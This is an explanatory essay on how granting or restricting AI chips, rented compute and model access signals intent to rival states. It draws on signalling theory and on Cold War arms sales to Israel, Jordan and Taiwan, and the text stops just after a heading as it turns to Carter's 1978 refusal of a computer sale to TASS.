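# How granting or restricting AI chips and model access signals intent to rivals

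## What granting or refusing technology can tell a rival

Governments decide which foreign buyers may have technology with military uses, and companies that run powerful computer systems decide who may use them. Each decision changes what the recipient can do and gives other governments evidence about the decision-maker's aims and strength. International relations scholars call an act or statement from which others draw such conclusions a signal, whether or not it was meant to inform anyone. Weapons sales were the usual example during the Cold War. In the 2020s, much of the argument has moved to artificial intelligence (AI) models and the chips that train and run them.

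In a hypothetical case, a Chinese cloud company orders several thousand advanced processors from a US chipmaker, which applies for an export licence, the government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), rejects the application.

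The buyer now has to find processors elsewhere, and it will wonder why it was refused. It knows things about itself that outsiders do not. If it has contracts with the Chinese army, the reason is obvious. If it has none, its managers will more readily suspect that BIS would have refused any large Chinese customer. Officials in an allied country such as Japan may conclude from the refusal that the United States will give up sales to protect a lead, and may expect to be asked to restrict Japanese exports too. In Beijing, the refusal may strengthen the containment reading, the belief that a restriction aims to hold back a country's whole development and not only its armed forces. Chinese officials can also infer that the United States presumably thinks the chips matter and that its own industry can do without the order, since it turned away a paying customer.

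All of this supposes that the ally and the rival hear of the refusal, and often they will not.

### Chips, rented compute and model access

BIS can withhold chips publicly or privately. To do so publicly, it publishes a rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, requiring a licence for a class of chip or a group of countries. One issue of December 2024 carried BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), together with changes to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face special licence requirements, and removals from a programme for pre-approved foreign users. By contrast, outsiders usually learn of a decision on one company's application only if the applicant, the buyer or an official discloses it. BIS can also write to a company to say that a particular shipment now needs a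 licence. A rule of November 2026 added a new power of this kind, under which BIS may either notify companies individually or amend the public regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Either method can stop the same shipment, but a foreign ministry can easily see only the amendment.

Once a chip has left the country, the seller cannot easily get it back, but the government can still narrow its lawful use. Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data centre needs a new authorisation to start using chips it already holds to serve certain restricted customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

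Those customers rent compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, over the internet from a data centre that owns the chips, so no hardware crosses a border to reach them. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips therefore seemed able to rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this practice to the surge of chip imports into Southeast Asia. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions in this way. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence when a data centre provides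 large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Although the rule is public, most contracts between data centres and their tenants are not, so a rival government may learn how much capacity its companies have lost only when they complain.

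Model access is permission to use a model, usually over the internet, without holding a copy of it. The developer grants access by opening an account and can end it by closing the account. It can also exclude a whole country or offer its strongest model to only a few customers. Outsiders see the announced policy but seldom the customer list. Governments can restrict model access by controlling the hardware. Jones Day notes that the November 2026 rule also requires a licence where rented compute trains or supplies models for restricted companies. The same rule removed a separate export control on model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A developer that publishes its weights cannot withdraw them, because anyone with enough hardware can keep running a copy.

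A company may grant or refuse technology without instructions from its government, but a rival may not believe that. Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system beat the best human players at the board game Go, as an extension of US state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries.

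### How far one act should change a belief

Suppose that the rival does see the act. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change from three numbers: the rival's belief beforehand, the probability that a sender bent on containment would act this way, and the probability that any other sender would. With C for containment and A for the act:

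P(C | A) = P(A | C) × P(C) ÷ (P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C))

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender seeks containment. It believes that a state seeking containment would have a 90% chance of issuing a broad chip ban, and that one with a different motive, such as a concern only about weapons, would have a 30% chance. After a ban, the rival's estimate that the sender seeks containment rises to 75% (0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60).

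Suppose the sender now sells the rival an older chip. The rival thinks a state that does not intend containment would do this with probability 0.6. But a containing state might do it too, with probability 0.5, to keep the rival reliant on the sender and deprive the rival's own chip industry of customers (the dependence reading of a sale). The rival's belief that the sender intends containment therefore falls only from 50% to about 45% (0.25 ÷ 0.55), even if the sender regards the sale as a large concession.

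A containing state can both ban its newest chips and sell an old one, which is why its probabilities for the two acts add up to more than one. If each kind of state makes the two decisions independently, a rival that sees both acts ends up about 71% confident that the sender is a containing state, close to its estimate after the ban alone. To lower that estimate much, the sender would have to do something a containing state would rarely do, perhaps sell its newest chip without restrictions. If the probability of such a sale is 0.1 for a containing state and 0.5 for another, seeing it would lower the rival's estimate from 50% to about 17%.

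Observers who agree on all these probabilities and reason correctly can still reach very different conclusions if their starting estimates differ. After the ban, an ally's estimate rises from 10% to 25%, while that of a suspicious adviser in the rival's capital rises from 80% to 92%.

Most of the disagreement, however, is about the 0.3, the probability that a state with purely military worries would ban chips broadly. Someone who thinks that weapons laboratories and online shops use the same processors, and that no inspector can keep the two uses apart, will put the figure much higher. At 0.8, the ban raises a 50% belief only to 53%. Someone who thinks a narrow list of military buyers would have been enough will put it lower and find the ban alarming. Nobody observes these probabilities directly, so an analyst has to argue for them from the sender's other conduct and the alternatives it had.

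### Sunk costs, tied hands and two further kinds

A costly signal persuades a rival when a sender with different aims would be unwilling to bear the cost of sending it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which costs money immediately, or they can tie their hands by making a commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found it puzzling that this logic does not seem to hold in every real case.

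Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two types of cost differ both in when they fall and in whether they depend on the sender's later actions. The sender bears a sunk cost now regardless of what it does next, but bears the cost of a broken promise later, and only if it breaks the promise. Combining the two properties gives four types, and Quek named the other two installment costs and reducible costs.

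| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Does its later conduct matter? | Example with technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | A government pays its chipmaker to scrap processors made for a foreign buyer |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A president publicly promises an ally ten years of chip supply |
| Installment | Later | No | A supplier takes on the yearly cost of guarding and inspecting a data centre abroad |
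| Reducible | At once | Yes, it recovers something if it follows through | A government stockpiles minerals before threatening a chip ban, so that retaliation will hurt less |

Installment costs, unlike sunk costs, fall in the future, so the rival has to guess whether the sender will keep paying them. In Quek's example of a nuclear base on an ally's soil, construction is a sunk cost, while upkeep, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for one NATO base, is an installment cost. If the sender could stop paying, it may also need to promise publicly that it will continue, so that the cost of breaking the promise makes future payment more credible.

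A reducible cost works by making the threat cheaper to carry out. Bomb shelters do little to win a war but save lives if one comes, so a state that builds them has made fighting less painful for itself. The mineral stockpile in the table follows the same logic. A government that never intends to impose the ban has bought a heap of metal it does not much need. Quek stresses that most real signals mix several types, and a chip agreement with an ally could easily contain all four. (Survey experiments, including Quek's, have tested whether people respond to each type as the theory predicts.)

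If a broad ban costs US chipmakers billions of dollars in sales, the loss suggests that the government cares a great deal about something, but it doesn't reveal the motive. A government that fears Chinese missiles and one that fears Chinese growth might accept the same loss. The officials who order the ban can also be fairly insulated from the loss, because shareholders bear most of it and officials feel it only through lost taxes and angry lobbyists.

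Reassurance, or convincing another state that one does not intend to harm it, is harder still. Patell and Guest consider a United States that might one day hold AI systems powerful enough to threaten other states' survival. They argue that sunk costs would be a poor way for it to signal restraint, because an aggressive state would give up just as much to send the signal and would gain even more from calming its adversaries. A milder version of this problem applies to ordinary sales. A seller might accept a low price to show goodwill, but a seller that wants a dependent customer might accept the same price.

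### Words that cost nothing

A state that grants or refuses technology usually explains why, and the explanation can be informative even though giving it takes little effort. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary, and Germany answered privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality. Germany had spent nothing and made no public promise, but from then on Russia expected it to support Austria-Hungary. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) explains why the answer was believable. When a state reveals hostile intentions, the other side may arm, look for new allies or even strike first, and a state that did not mean what it said would have little reason to take that risk.

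When officials announce export controls, the assurance "We only want to keep these chips out of weapons" is weak evidence of their intent. A state trying to contain its rival would say this as readily as any other, because a rival that believes it will respond more mildly. The rival has better reason to believe an official who says the aim is to keep it a generation behind, since saying so invites retaliation. One candid speech may outweigh many denials, though it may not settle the matter, because an official may also talk tough to please voters.

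Silence is also unreliable evidence of a state's intent. In some versions of Trager's model, a highly resolved state hides its resolve so that the other side will not prepare. A government that planned to cut a rival off in five years would have the same reason to keep selling quietly until then.

### Why a delivery is more than a promise

A promise to transfer technology changes beliefs, and a government can still break it before delivery, though not without consequences. Delivery also changes what the recipient can do. Trager makes a similar point about a state's own weapons: building arms directly shifts the balance of capabilities, and it may also reveal intentions if the arms are so expensive that a less resolved state would not have bought them. Transfers have the same two effects, but the new capability belongs to someone else, so even a rival fully convinced of the seller's good intentions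 must plan for the aircraft its neighbour now has.

A rival can also learn about the sender's intent by watching how the recipient reacts. Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, models a sender, a weaker state that it may support (the protégé), and that state's rival. The sender declares its support, which takes no resources. If the protégé believes the declaration, it makes bolder demands, the rival may reject them, and a war may follow in which the sender has to fight or abandon its protégé. A sender that does not intend to fight has reason to avoid this, so a declaration of support is informative. In an extension of the model, only the protégé learns anything useful directly from the sender's private message, and the rival infers the sender's position from the protégé's behavior.

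A little algebra shows when this works. Let h be the probability that the rival resists the bold demand, q the share of the disputed good that the protégé holds today, x the share it gets if the rival gives way, and p the protégé's chance of winning everything in a war that it fights alone. The sender values the outcome as the protégé does. If it does not mean to fight, silence gives it q and a bluff gives it hp + (1 − h)x, so it prefers silence only when

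h ≥ (x − q) ÷ (x − p).

With illustrative values of q = 0.7, x = 1 and p = 0.2, the rival must be at least 37.5% likely to resist. This probability also has an upper limit, because even a willing sender stays silent when war is nearly certain.

If the sender also ships weapons that raise p to 0.5, the threshold climbs to 60%. Trager's model covers statements, not shipments, but the formula suggests that arming a protégé can weaken the statements that accompany the arms, because abandoning a well-armed protégé is less disastrous. A rival could reasonably take a large delivery either as proof that the sender stands behind the protégé or as a sign that the sender would like the protégé to manage alone.

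This is one reason audiences disagree about a single act. They begin with different beliefs, as in the Bayes example, and they also care about different things. In Trager's discussion of Taiwan, a firm US commitment to Taiwanese independence, even a private one, would encourage Taiwan to take steps that might provoke a Chinese attack, and Chinese officials would be right to conclude that the United States had become more committed. A sender therefore cannot easily reassure the recipient without alarming the rival.

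### Intent and capability

A rival should distinguish what a decision to grant or refuse technology suggests about intent, or what the sender wants, from what it suggests about capability, or what the sender or recipient can do. Refusing a chip licence may suggest that the sender is hostile, that it thinks it has a lead worth guarding, or both. Sales are just as ambiguous. A government that permits the export of an older chip may be friendly, may have much better chips in reserve, or may fear that the buyer's own industry will soon catch up and want the revenue before it does.

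Patell and Guest separate three doubts an adversary might have about advanced AI in US hands. It may doubt that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten other states' survival. The first two doubts concern capability and the third concerns intent. Most acts provide much more evidence about one of the three than about the others. A company's demonstration of a startling new model gives a rival good evidence about the second doubt and almost none about the third. If the rival believes a US promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, that promise is evidence about the third doubt but reveals almost nothing about the second.

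What a transfer signals about intentions can also become outdated while its practical effects continue. Intentions can change with an election, a problem that Patell and Guest call type shift. They also describe power shift, in which a state's conduct while others can still check it may be a poor guide to its conduct once they cannot. A delivered chip, however, keeps working under whichever government comes next. A cautious rival may therefore give more weight to a transfer's practical effects than to the intentions it seems to signal, and a sender that has considered only the friendly signal will find the reaction ungrateful.

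### Four questions for any grant or refusal

What a rival can learn from a grant or refusal of technology depends first on the size of the sacrifice and who bears the loss. A rival learns little from a small sacrifice, as Trager notes of arms spending below a certain threshold. Even a large one reveals little about the sender's aims if senders with quite different aims would have made it.

A rival can also check whether the sender's conduct fits its stated purpose. A government that says it is worried about military use, and takes the trouble to exempt civilian buyers, gives some evidence that it means what it says. If the restriction covers far more than the stated purpose requires, the rival has grounds for suspicion, though the drafters may have been unable to write a narrower rule.

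The same decision can have several explanations. Governments refuse licences to protect secrets, to please a legislature or to gain something to trade in a negotiation. They approve sales because a company lobbied well. A decision may also result from a dispute between departments, in which case it reveals less about any single national aim. Bayes' rule compares how likely the decision is if the government has the suspected intent with how likely it is otherwise. The more plausible these other explanations are, the closer those two probabilities are and the less the decision should change anyone's mind.

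Finally, what an audience did after a grant or refusal is easier to establish than what it believed, but the same response can have several explanations. A country that spends heavily on its own chip industry after a ban may have concluded that the sender wants to contain it. It may equally have concluded that foreign supply is unreliable whatever the sender wants, or it may have planned the spending years before. Better evidence comes from a response that makes sense under only one reading of the sender's aims, or from what officials wrote to each other at the time, before they had a public position to defend.

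## Cold War arms sales to Israel, its neighbours and Taiwan

During the Cold War, American officials debating arms sales often wrote down how they expected other governments to interpret a sale. Many of those papers are now public, so historians can compare what US leaders meant by a sale with what the buyer and its enemies did next. Egyptian, Syrian and Chinese archives are much less open, so the evidence for what those governments believed comes largely from their actions and from foreigners' reports.

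*Beyond Military Power* (Spindel, 2018) uses US archives to argue that governments show how close they are politically through the arms they transfer. In 2013 Turkey, a NATO member, announced that it would buy a missile-defence system from China. Turkey had paid nothing yet, and the system was probably capable, but its allies immediately condemned the plan and discussed it at a NATO summit. They objected partly because the system would not work with NATO equipment, but mostly because China was selling it.

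Spindel argues that a signal's credibility comes from a shared understanding of what particular weapons mean, whereas most signalling theory attributes it to the signal's cost. Spindel compares a prestigious jet to an engagement ring, because onlookers recognise both as promises of future support.

### Boom, bling, backbone and blip

Spindel classifies weapons by military utility, meaning how much they add to the buyer's ability to fight, and by prestige, the common belief that some weapons are special. "Boom" weapons, such as the F-15 fighter, have both. "Bling" weapons have prestige but little utility. Her example is the F-104 Starfighter, a very fast, shiny jet that performed poorly in air combat and that the American diplomat George Ball called a "glamour object". "Backbone" equipment, such as jeeps and transport aircraft, is useful but has little prestige, and "blip" items, such as rifles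 and ammunition, have little of either.

Utility depends on the buyer. Tanks, for example, are worth more to Egypt than to the island of Singapore. Prestige does not simply follow price or sophistication. Tanker aircraft are technically advanced and hard to fly but carry little prestige.

The signal an arms transfer sends depends on what the buyer expected. A routine delivery between allies confirms that their relationship has not changed. A better weapon than expected suggests a closer relationship (an upgrade), while a refusal or a lesser weapon suggests a more distant one (a downgrade). After an upgrade, Spindel expects a state that is satisfied with the status quo to coordinate more closely with its supplier, and a state that wants to overturn it to become more aggressive. After a downgrade, the theory predicts that a satisfied state will seek a compromise with its enemies and a dissatisfied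 one will act before its support disappears. Either may look for a new patron. Because the theory allows so many responses, an analyst can test it only by establishing the buyer's expectations and aims before looking at what the buyer did.

### The sales before the 1967 war

France was Israel's main arms supplier from 1956. It sold Israel tanks and fighters and helped build its nuclear reactor at Dimona, while the Soviet Union armed Egypt. The United States tried to stay on good terms with both sides. *To arm or to ally?* (Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper, 2016) traces US decisions through government documents. In May 1963 Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, asked President Kennedy for a public security pact or for weapons equal to those of the Arab states, offering to forgo nuclear weapons in return. Kennedy refused the pact. His administration did sell Israel Hawk anti-aircraft missiles,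 after the Defense Department pointed to Egypt's new Soviet bombers, but it described the sale as a single decision to meet a specific need.

When Israel then asked for tanks, US military planners agreed that Israel's existing tanks were obsolete. Other officials worried that supplying American tanks would strengthen the US commitment to Israel "in Arab eyes", so the government encouraged West Germany to supply them instead. West German tanks would have strengthened Israel's army just as much, so the officials were evidently trying to avoid signalling a stronger commitment. The arrangement proved unreliable. When the United States negotiated a tank sale to Jordan, which Israel regarded as hostile, the US government agreed to sell tanks to Israel as well.

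The Soviet Union also offered King Hussein of Jordan the advanced MiG-21 fighter at two-thirds of the usual price, and joined Egypt in pressing him to buy Soviet jets as a way of siding with "anti-imperialist" forces. Hussein did not want to align himself with Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and turned to the United States.

Spindel finds that people in the region openly treated weapons as political statements. Shimon Peres, who had helped to run Israel's defence ministry, wrote in 1970 that the sale of jets was "a marked expression of political friendship". The US ambassador in Damascus reported in 1964 that Syrians saw tanks as a prime symbol of military strength, whether or not they made military sense. Also in 1964, John Bovey, at the US embassy in Paris, wrote that French weapons had led Arabs to see Israel as a tool of the imperialists. He added that the weapons had kept Egypt's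 attention on Israel while France was fighting in North Africa. Peres's testimony is first-hand, though he had a stake in the French relationship. The diplomats were reporting other people's beliefs and could have been wrong about them.

By early 1967 King Hussein of Jordan expected to receive F-104s. The United States sent him a small consignment that included rifles and utility trucks, and Spindel argues that this convinced him he could no longer count on American support. In April the United States also turned down several Israeli requests. Egypt moved troops into the Sinai on 15 May and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping on 22 May. On 30 May Hussein reversed his earlier policy and signed a defence pact with Egypt. France stopped arms deliveries to Israel in early June. On Spindel's account, Israel faced a new coalition and doubted both its patrons when it destroyed the Egyptian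 air force on 5 June.

A change in the military balance cannot easily explain this sequence. In September 1966, the CIA judged that Israel was qualitatively superior to any combination of Arab states it was likely to fight. A month before the war, Israeli intelligence thought war was a very distant prospect, partly because the Arab governments were on bad terms with each other. Hussein's pact with Nasser removed one reason for that view.

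But the dates are also a reason not to overstate the role of arms. Egypt closed the straits, which Israel regarded as a cause for war, eight days before Jordan signed its pact. France imposed its embargo only days before the attack. Some historians give more weight to domestic politics in Egypt and Israel, or to manipulated Soviet intelligence that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border. Hussein's disappointment over the jets may help explain why he sided with Egypt, but he might have signed the pact anyway if he expected war on his border.

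Spindel's evidence is more persuasive on how badly a sender can misjudge its audience. US officials saw the Middle East as part of the contest with the Soviet Union, while governments there were thinking about their neighbours. US officials made the same mistake in South Asia, where they armed India against China and were surprised by the outrage in Pakistan.

### Arms, an alliance, both or neither

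A great power that protects a weaker client state risks being drawn into the client's wars, but if it promises too little, the client fears abandonment. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues call the choice of what to provide the "patron's dilemma". They treat a defence pact as a way for the patron to tie its own hands and an arms transfer as a sunk cost. They argue that the patron chooses by judging how far it and the client fear the same enemy and whether the client can deter that enemy alone.

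| | Client is too weak to deter its main enemy | Client is strong enough |
|---|---|---|
| Security interests closely match | Costly arms and a defence pact | A defence pact without costly arms |
| Security interests partly match | Costly arms without an unconditional pact | Neither |

Arms count as costly here if they meet at least two of three conditions: the client gets a large share of the patron's military aid, the weapons are offensive, or the supply is regular and institutionalised. The theory helps explain why, in 2015, treaty allies received only 2% of US foreign military financing, while five countries without a treaty, led by Israel, received more than 90%.

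The term "sunk cost" describes gifts and cheap credit better than sales. A patron that sells jets at full price gets its money back, so the main drawback may be that the sale angers other governments. When Israel asked for F-4 Phantom fighters in early 1968, US officials spent far more time on that anger than on the price.

Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, suspected that Israel's prime minister wanted a firmer commitment to Israel's security more than any particular number of aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought Israel's air force could cope with any threat for the next 18 months. Johnson delayed the sale, then approved it after new Soviet deliveries to Egypt and pressure from Congress. He also obtained a promise that Israel would not use the aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues attribute the decision to a changed view of Israel's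 ability to deter its enemies. Spindel sees the sale as an upgrade that made Israel more willing to consult the United States, and more restrained in 1973 than in 1967, though she accepts that confidence after the 1967 victory also contributed. These accounts are compatible, since the first explains why Johnson sold the jets and the second explains how Israel interpreted the sale.

### Taiwan keeps the arms and loses the alliance

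In 1954 the United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan, which also feared China's communist government. It armed the island but withheld landing craft and bombers because Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, might have used them to attack the mainland. By the early 1970s President Nixon wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, so American and Taiwanese interests matched less closely.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Chinese leaders that the United States had ended its naval patrol of the Taiwan Strait, removed a squadron of tanker aircraft and cut its military advisory group by 20%. He did not tell them that military assistance to Taiwan would grow. Planned credits and grants rose from $56 million in fiscal year 1972 to $141 million in 1975, according to Yarhi-Milo and colleagues. The United States also let Taiwan help build F-5E fighters and buy Hawk missiles.

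In December 1978 the Carter administration told Taiwan that it would recognise the government in Beijing, and that after a year Taiwan could again buy "carefully selected defensive weapons". Congress, angry that Carter had not consulted it, passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, which committed the United States to supply defensive arms but did not oblige it to fight. The mutual defence treaty with Taiwan lapsed in 1980.

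US officials chose the weapons with both Taiwan and China in mind. They offered the short-range F-5 and refused the F-4 and F-16, which could have struck the mainland. National Security Council staff thought that Hawk missiles, more F-5Es and perhaps Harpoon missiles would reassure Taiwan and also send "the right signal to Peking". The sale was supposed to show Taiwan that it still had American support. It was also supposed to show China that attacking Taiwan would bring heavy losses, and that the United States was not equipping Taiwan to attack the mainland.

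The Carter administration wrongly expected China to accept this without protest. Chinese officials warned in spring 1979 that such acts would harm relations, and in 1981 they demanded an end to all arms sales. In August 1982 they settled for a statement that the United States would gradually reduce the sales, with no end date. President Reagan meanwhile gave Taiwan assurances, and a secret directive tied any reduction to China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution.

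China's protests are weak evidence that it saw the sales as hostile, because it had little to lose by protesting and won a concession by doing so. China kept its new relationship with the United States, which shows at least that it found the sales tolerable. In 1978, American officials saw some signs that Chinese leaders valued the US link to Taiwan, because it discouraged the island from seeking another protector or changing its status on its own. If so, Chinese leaders saw an arrangement meant partly to deter China as a restraint on Taiwan.

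Cooper, Yarhi-Milo and Lanoszka (2017), in *How can Donald Trump reassure nervous U.S. allies?*, recommend arms for such periods because they usually attract less attention than new treaties or troop deployments. This seems to contradict Spindel, who argues that the most prestigious weapons work because everyone notices them. In practice, the supplier can choose how much attention a sale attracts. Carter's officials reconsidered selling Taiwan the F-4 because it would dramatise American support, but Secretary of State Cyrus Vance still advised against the sale.

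The patron's dilemma explains the direction of US policy toward Taiwan better than its timing. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues date the divergence of interests to 1972, but the treaty lasted until 1980, so Taiwan had both the arms and the treaty for most of the 1970s.

### The arms trade between the world wars

Israel and Taiwan are prominent cases in which governments weighed every shipment carefully. In *Sharing rivals, sending weapons*, Mehrl, Seussler and Thurner (2023) looked for a wider pattern in the years 1920–1939, before two superpowers divided the world into blocs. For each year and each ordered pair of countries, they recorded whether the first country sent the second at least one military aircraft, warship or armoured vehicle. Only 1.8% of the 59,400 observations show a transfer.

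An ordinary regression would treat each pair of countries as independent, but a country's sales to one buyer may well affect its sales to others. The researchers therefore used a temporal exponential random graph model, which estimates the chance of each link while allowing for the pattern of links around it. They fitted it to 14 overlapping four-year periods and controlled for wealth, distance, alliances, military strength and past trade. Two countries were consistently more likely to trade arms if they had a rival in common. France, for instance, armed Poland when both feared Germany and the Soviet Union. Each additional shared rival raised the probability of a transfer by up to 1 percentage point, a large increase relative to the average of 1.8%. In a second network model the effect was weaker, and in the first and last periods it was indistinguishable from zero.

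When a government sees another country arm its enemy, the sale is useful but modest evidence that the seller also regards the government as a rival. Suppose the government initially thinks there is a 50% chance of this. If such rivalry would raise the probability of the sale from 1.8% to 2.8%, seeing the sale should raise the government's estimate to about 61%.

Rivalry between the seller and the buyer themselves had no clear effect on arms transfers, except in the second model for 1936–39, when it reduced them. Mehrl and colleagues suggest this may be because governments had little control over private arms makers for much of the period. American companies were still exporting military aircraft to Japan in 1938. There may also have been too few transfers to reveal a reluctance to arm rivals. Rivals made up about 2.4% of pairs, so trading at the average rate would have produced only about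 five transfers between them in a four-year period.

### Profit and the balance of power

Sellers do care about money. In October 2018 President Trump refused to halt arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the journalist Jamal Khashoggi disappeared, arguing that a halt would hurt the US economy (Spindel 2018, *With Arms Sales, "It's Not Just the Economy, Stupid"*). But a seller interested only in profit would not have refused F-4s to Taiwan, steered Israel's tank order to West Germany or offered Jordan a one-third discount on its best fighter. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues add that US officials seldom mentioned commercial motives in their papers on Taiwan. Officials may be reluctant to write such motives down, so the refusals are better evidence that profit was not the only motive.

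The balance of power is a stronger competing explanation, although Spindel (2025) argues in *Boom, Bling, Backbone, or Blip?* that many transfers do not follow its logic. American officials assessed the balance before nearly every decision on Israel and Taiwan, and the interwar pattern of arming a rival's rival also fits balancing. The Phantom sale is harder to explain this way because Israel had no immediate military need for the jets, so a balance-of-power account has to rely on forecasts of the effects of later Soviet deliveries.

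The military balance explains much of why the United States sold arms, but not why officials cared which country was seen to supply tanks, or why they considered how dramatic an F-4 sale would seem. Signalling explains those choices, and perhaps Hussein's reaction to receiving trucks when he had expected jets.

### What carries over from jets to chips

The most advanced AI chips have the prestige of a boom weapon, and a government can reward a friendly buyer with them much as it once did with fighter jets. The buyer's expectations matter as they did with jets, but they change faster. A jet could remain impressive for a decade, but chipmakers release a new generation every year or two, so a chip that would have been an upgrade when the buyer asked for it may look like a downgrade by the time the government grants the licence.

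In late 1967 the Soviet Union sent a squadron of bombers to visit Egypt, and the US State Department understood the visit as a gesture of support. Chips are much harder to see than bombers, so the parties to a chip sale have more control over who receives the signal.

Buyers of AI chips depend on resupply, but less immediately than buyers of arms do. Nixon's officials noted that selling sophisticated equipment implied an obligation to keep supplying it, because a jet without spare parts soon stops flying. An installed chip can run for years without its maker's help, though the buyer will want software support and the next generation. Cutting off supply therefore threatens a chip buyer's future plans more than its present capacity. Even with weapons, dependence gives the supplier only limited influence. Spindel (2023) observes in *Arms for influence?* that major powers often meet obstacles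 when they try to steer their junior partners.

The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, which was central to arms sales to Taiwan, hardly applies to AI chips. Officials could point to the F-5's short range as a sign of restraint, but the same processor can serve a hospital or a missile designer. A chip seller therefore has to reassure rivals by limiting quantity, performance or customers, which are harder for them to verify than an aircraft's range.

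Peres noted that only five countries produced jets and that their governments closely supervised every sale. Private companies sell chips, often to other private companies, and other governments can learn little about a government's intentions from a sale that needs no licence, as with those American aircraft in Japan. Once a government requires a licence, approving or refusing a sale becomes its own act. The buyer of chips may also be the rival itself. The United States could sell Taiwan one fighter and refuse it another while China watched, but when a Chinese company applies for American chips, the buyer is in the same country as the suspicious government.

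## A computer refused to the Soviet Union in 1978

In July 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of an American computer to TASS, the official Soviet news agency, days after a Moscow court sentenced the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky to 13 years' imprisonment. Because TASS belonged to the Soviet government, Soviet leaders were both the recipients of the refusal and its main audience. TASS could ask for a weaker computer if the United States feared what the machine could do, but that would not help if the objection was to the trials of dissidents.

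### The machine and what TASS wanted it for

TASS had chosen Sperry Univac, the computer division of Sperry Rand, to build a message-switching network that would receive and route reports from TASS and foreign news agencies during the 1980 Moscow Olympics. *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics* (Allen, 1978) described the order as about $20 million worth of Univac 1100-series computers from a factory in Roseville, Minnesota. Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* put the cancelled sale at only $6.8 million. Neither article explains the difference, but the larger figure may cover the whole project and the smaller one a first order.

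Export officials originally told American computer companies that they would not approve any advanced message-switching network for the Soviet Union, because they assumed that running one would teach Soviet engineers how to improve military communications. Soviet officials replied that the United States could hardly demand more freedom for Western reporters in Moscow while denying TASS better equipment. They also said they would blame the White House for any harm to Olympic coverage.

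By 11 July 1978 the application was before the Commerce Department, which had to consult the CIA and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Allen reported that the CIA and the Defense Department were still worried about military uses. But he also cited the trade weekly Electronic News, which expected the government to approve the sale if the system had proper safeguards.

### From the trial to the refusal

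Soviet leaders had prepared for American objections to the trial. Police arrested Shcharansky, a leader of the Jewish emigration movement, in March 1977, and the authorities waited for a politically suitable moment to try him, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *Shcharansky's upcoming trial* (2018). The archive's record of a Politburo discussion on 22 June 1978 includes a suggestion that the Soviet ambassador in Washington tell Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that the trial would be closed to the public and that the court had plenty of material on Shcharansky's links with the CIA.

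On 7 July the State Department warned publicly that the fate of Shcharansky and another dissident, Alexander Ginzburg, would be "an important indicator" of Soviet attitudes. The Michigan Daily (1978) reported that Carter had cleared the statement. The United States also cancelled two lower-level missions to the Soviet Union, according to Past Daily's *July 11 1978 A Matter of SALT and Dissidents*. Vance still met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva on 12 and 13 July, mainly to discuss nuclear arms control. The State Department's *July–December 1978*, a list of diplomatic papers, includes a White House message to Vance for that trip. The department's index describes it as a message from Carter to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, on dissidents.

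The court sentenced Shcharansky on 14 July. Carter was at an economic summit in Bonn until 17 July. At about the time he returned, he announced that he was cancelling the TASS sale and requiring a licence for every export of oil technology to the Soviet Union. Computer exports had needed approval for years, but the oil controls were new.

The announcement was oddly quiet for a public protest. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union* reports that the news leaked to a few reporters before a deputy assistant secretary of commerce confirmed it. Carter explained the decision privately to about twenty members of Congress. Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, and Representative Barber Conable both called it appropriate, though Conable also called it "a half measure". Senator Frank Church said that everyone in the room had approved, but he doubted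 that direct reprisals would work against a government that had ruled by police methods for so long.

On 20 July a reporter asked Carter how far he intended to take his reprisals. He answered that the United States had expressed its "displeasure" in "a very moderate way" (Carter 1978, *The President's News Conference*). He denied any vendetta, said he would like more trade with the Soviet Union, and said he hoped American athletes would compete in Moscow.

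### Denial or disapproval

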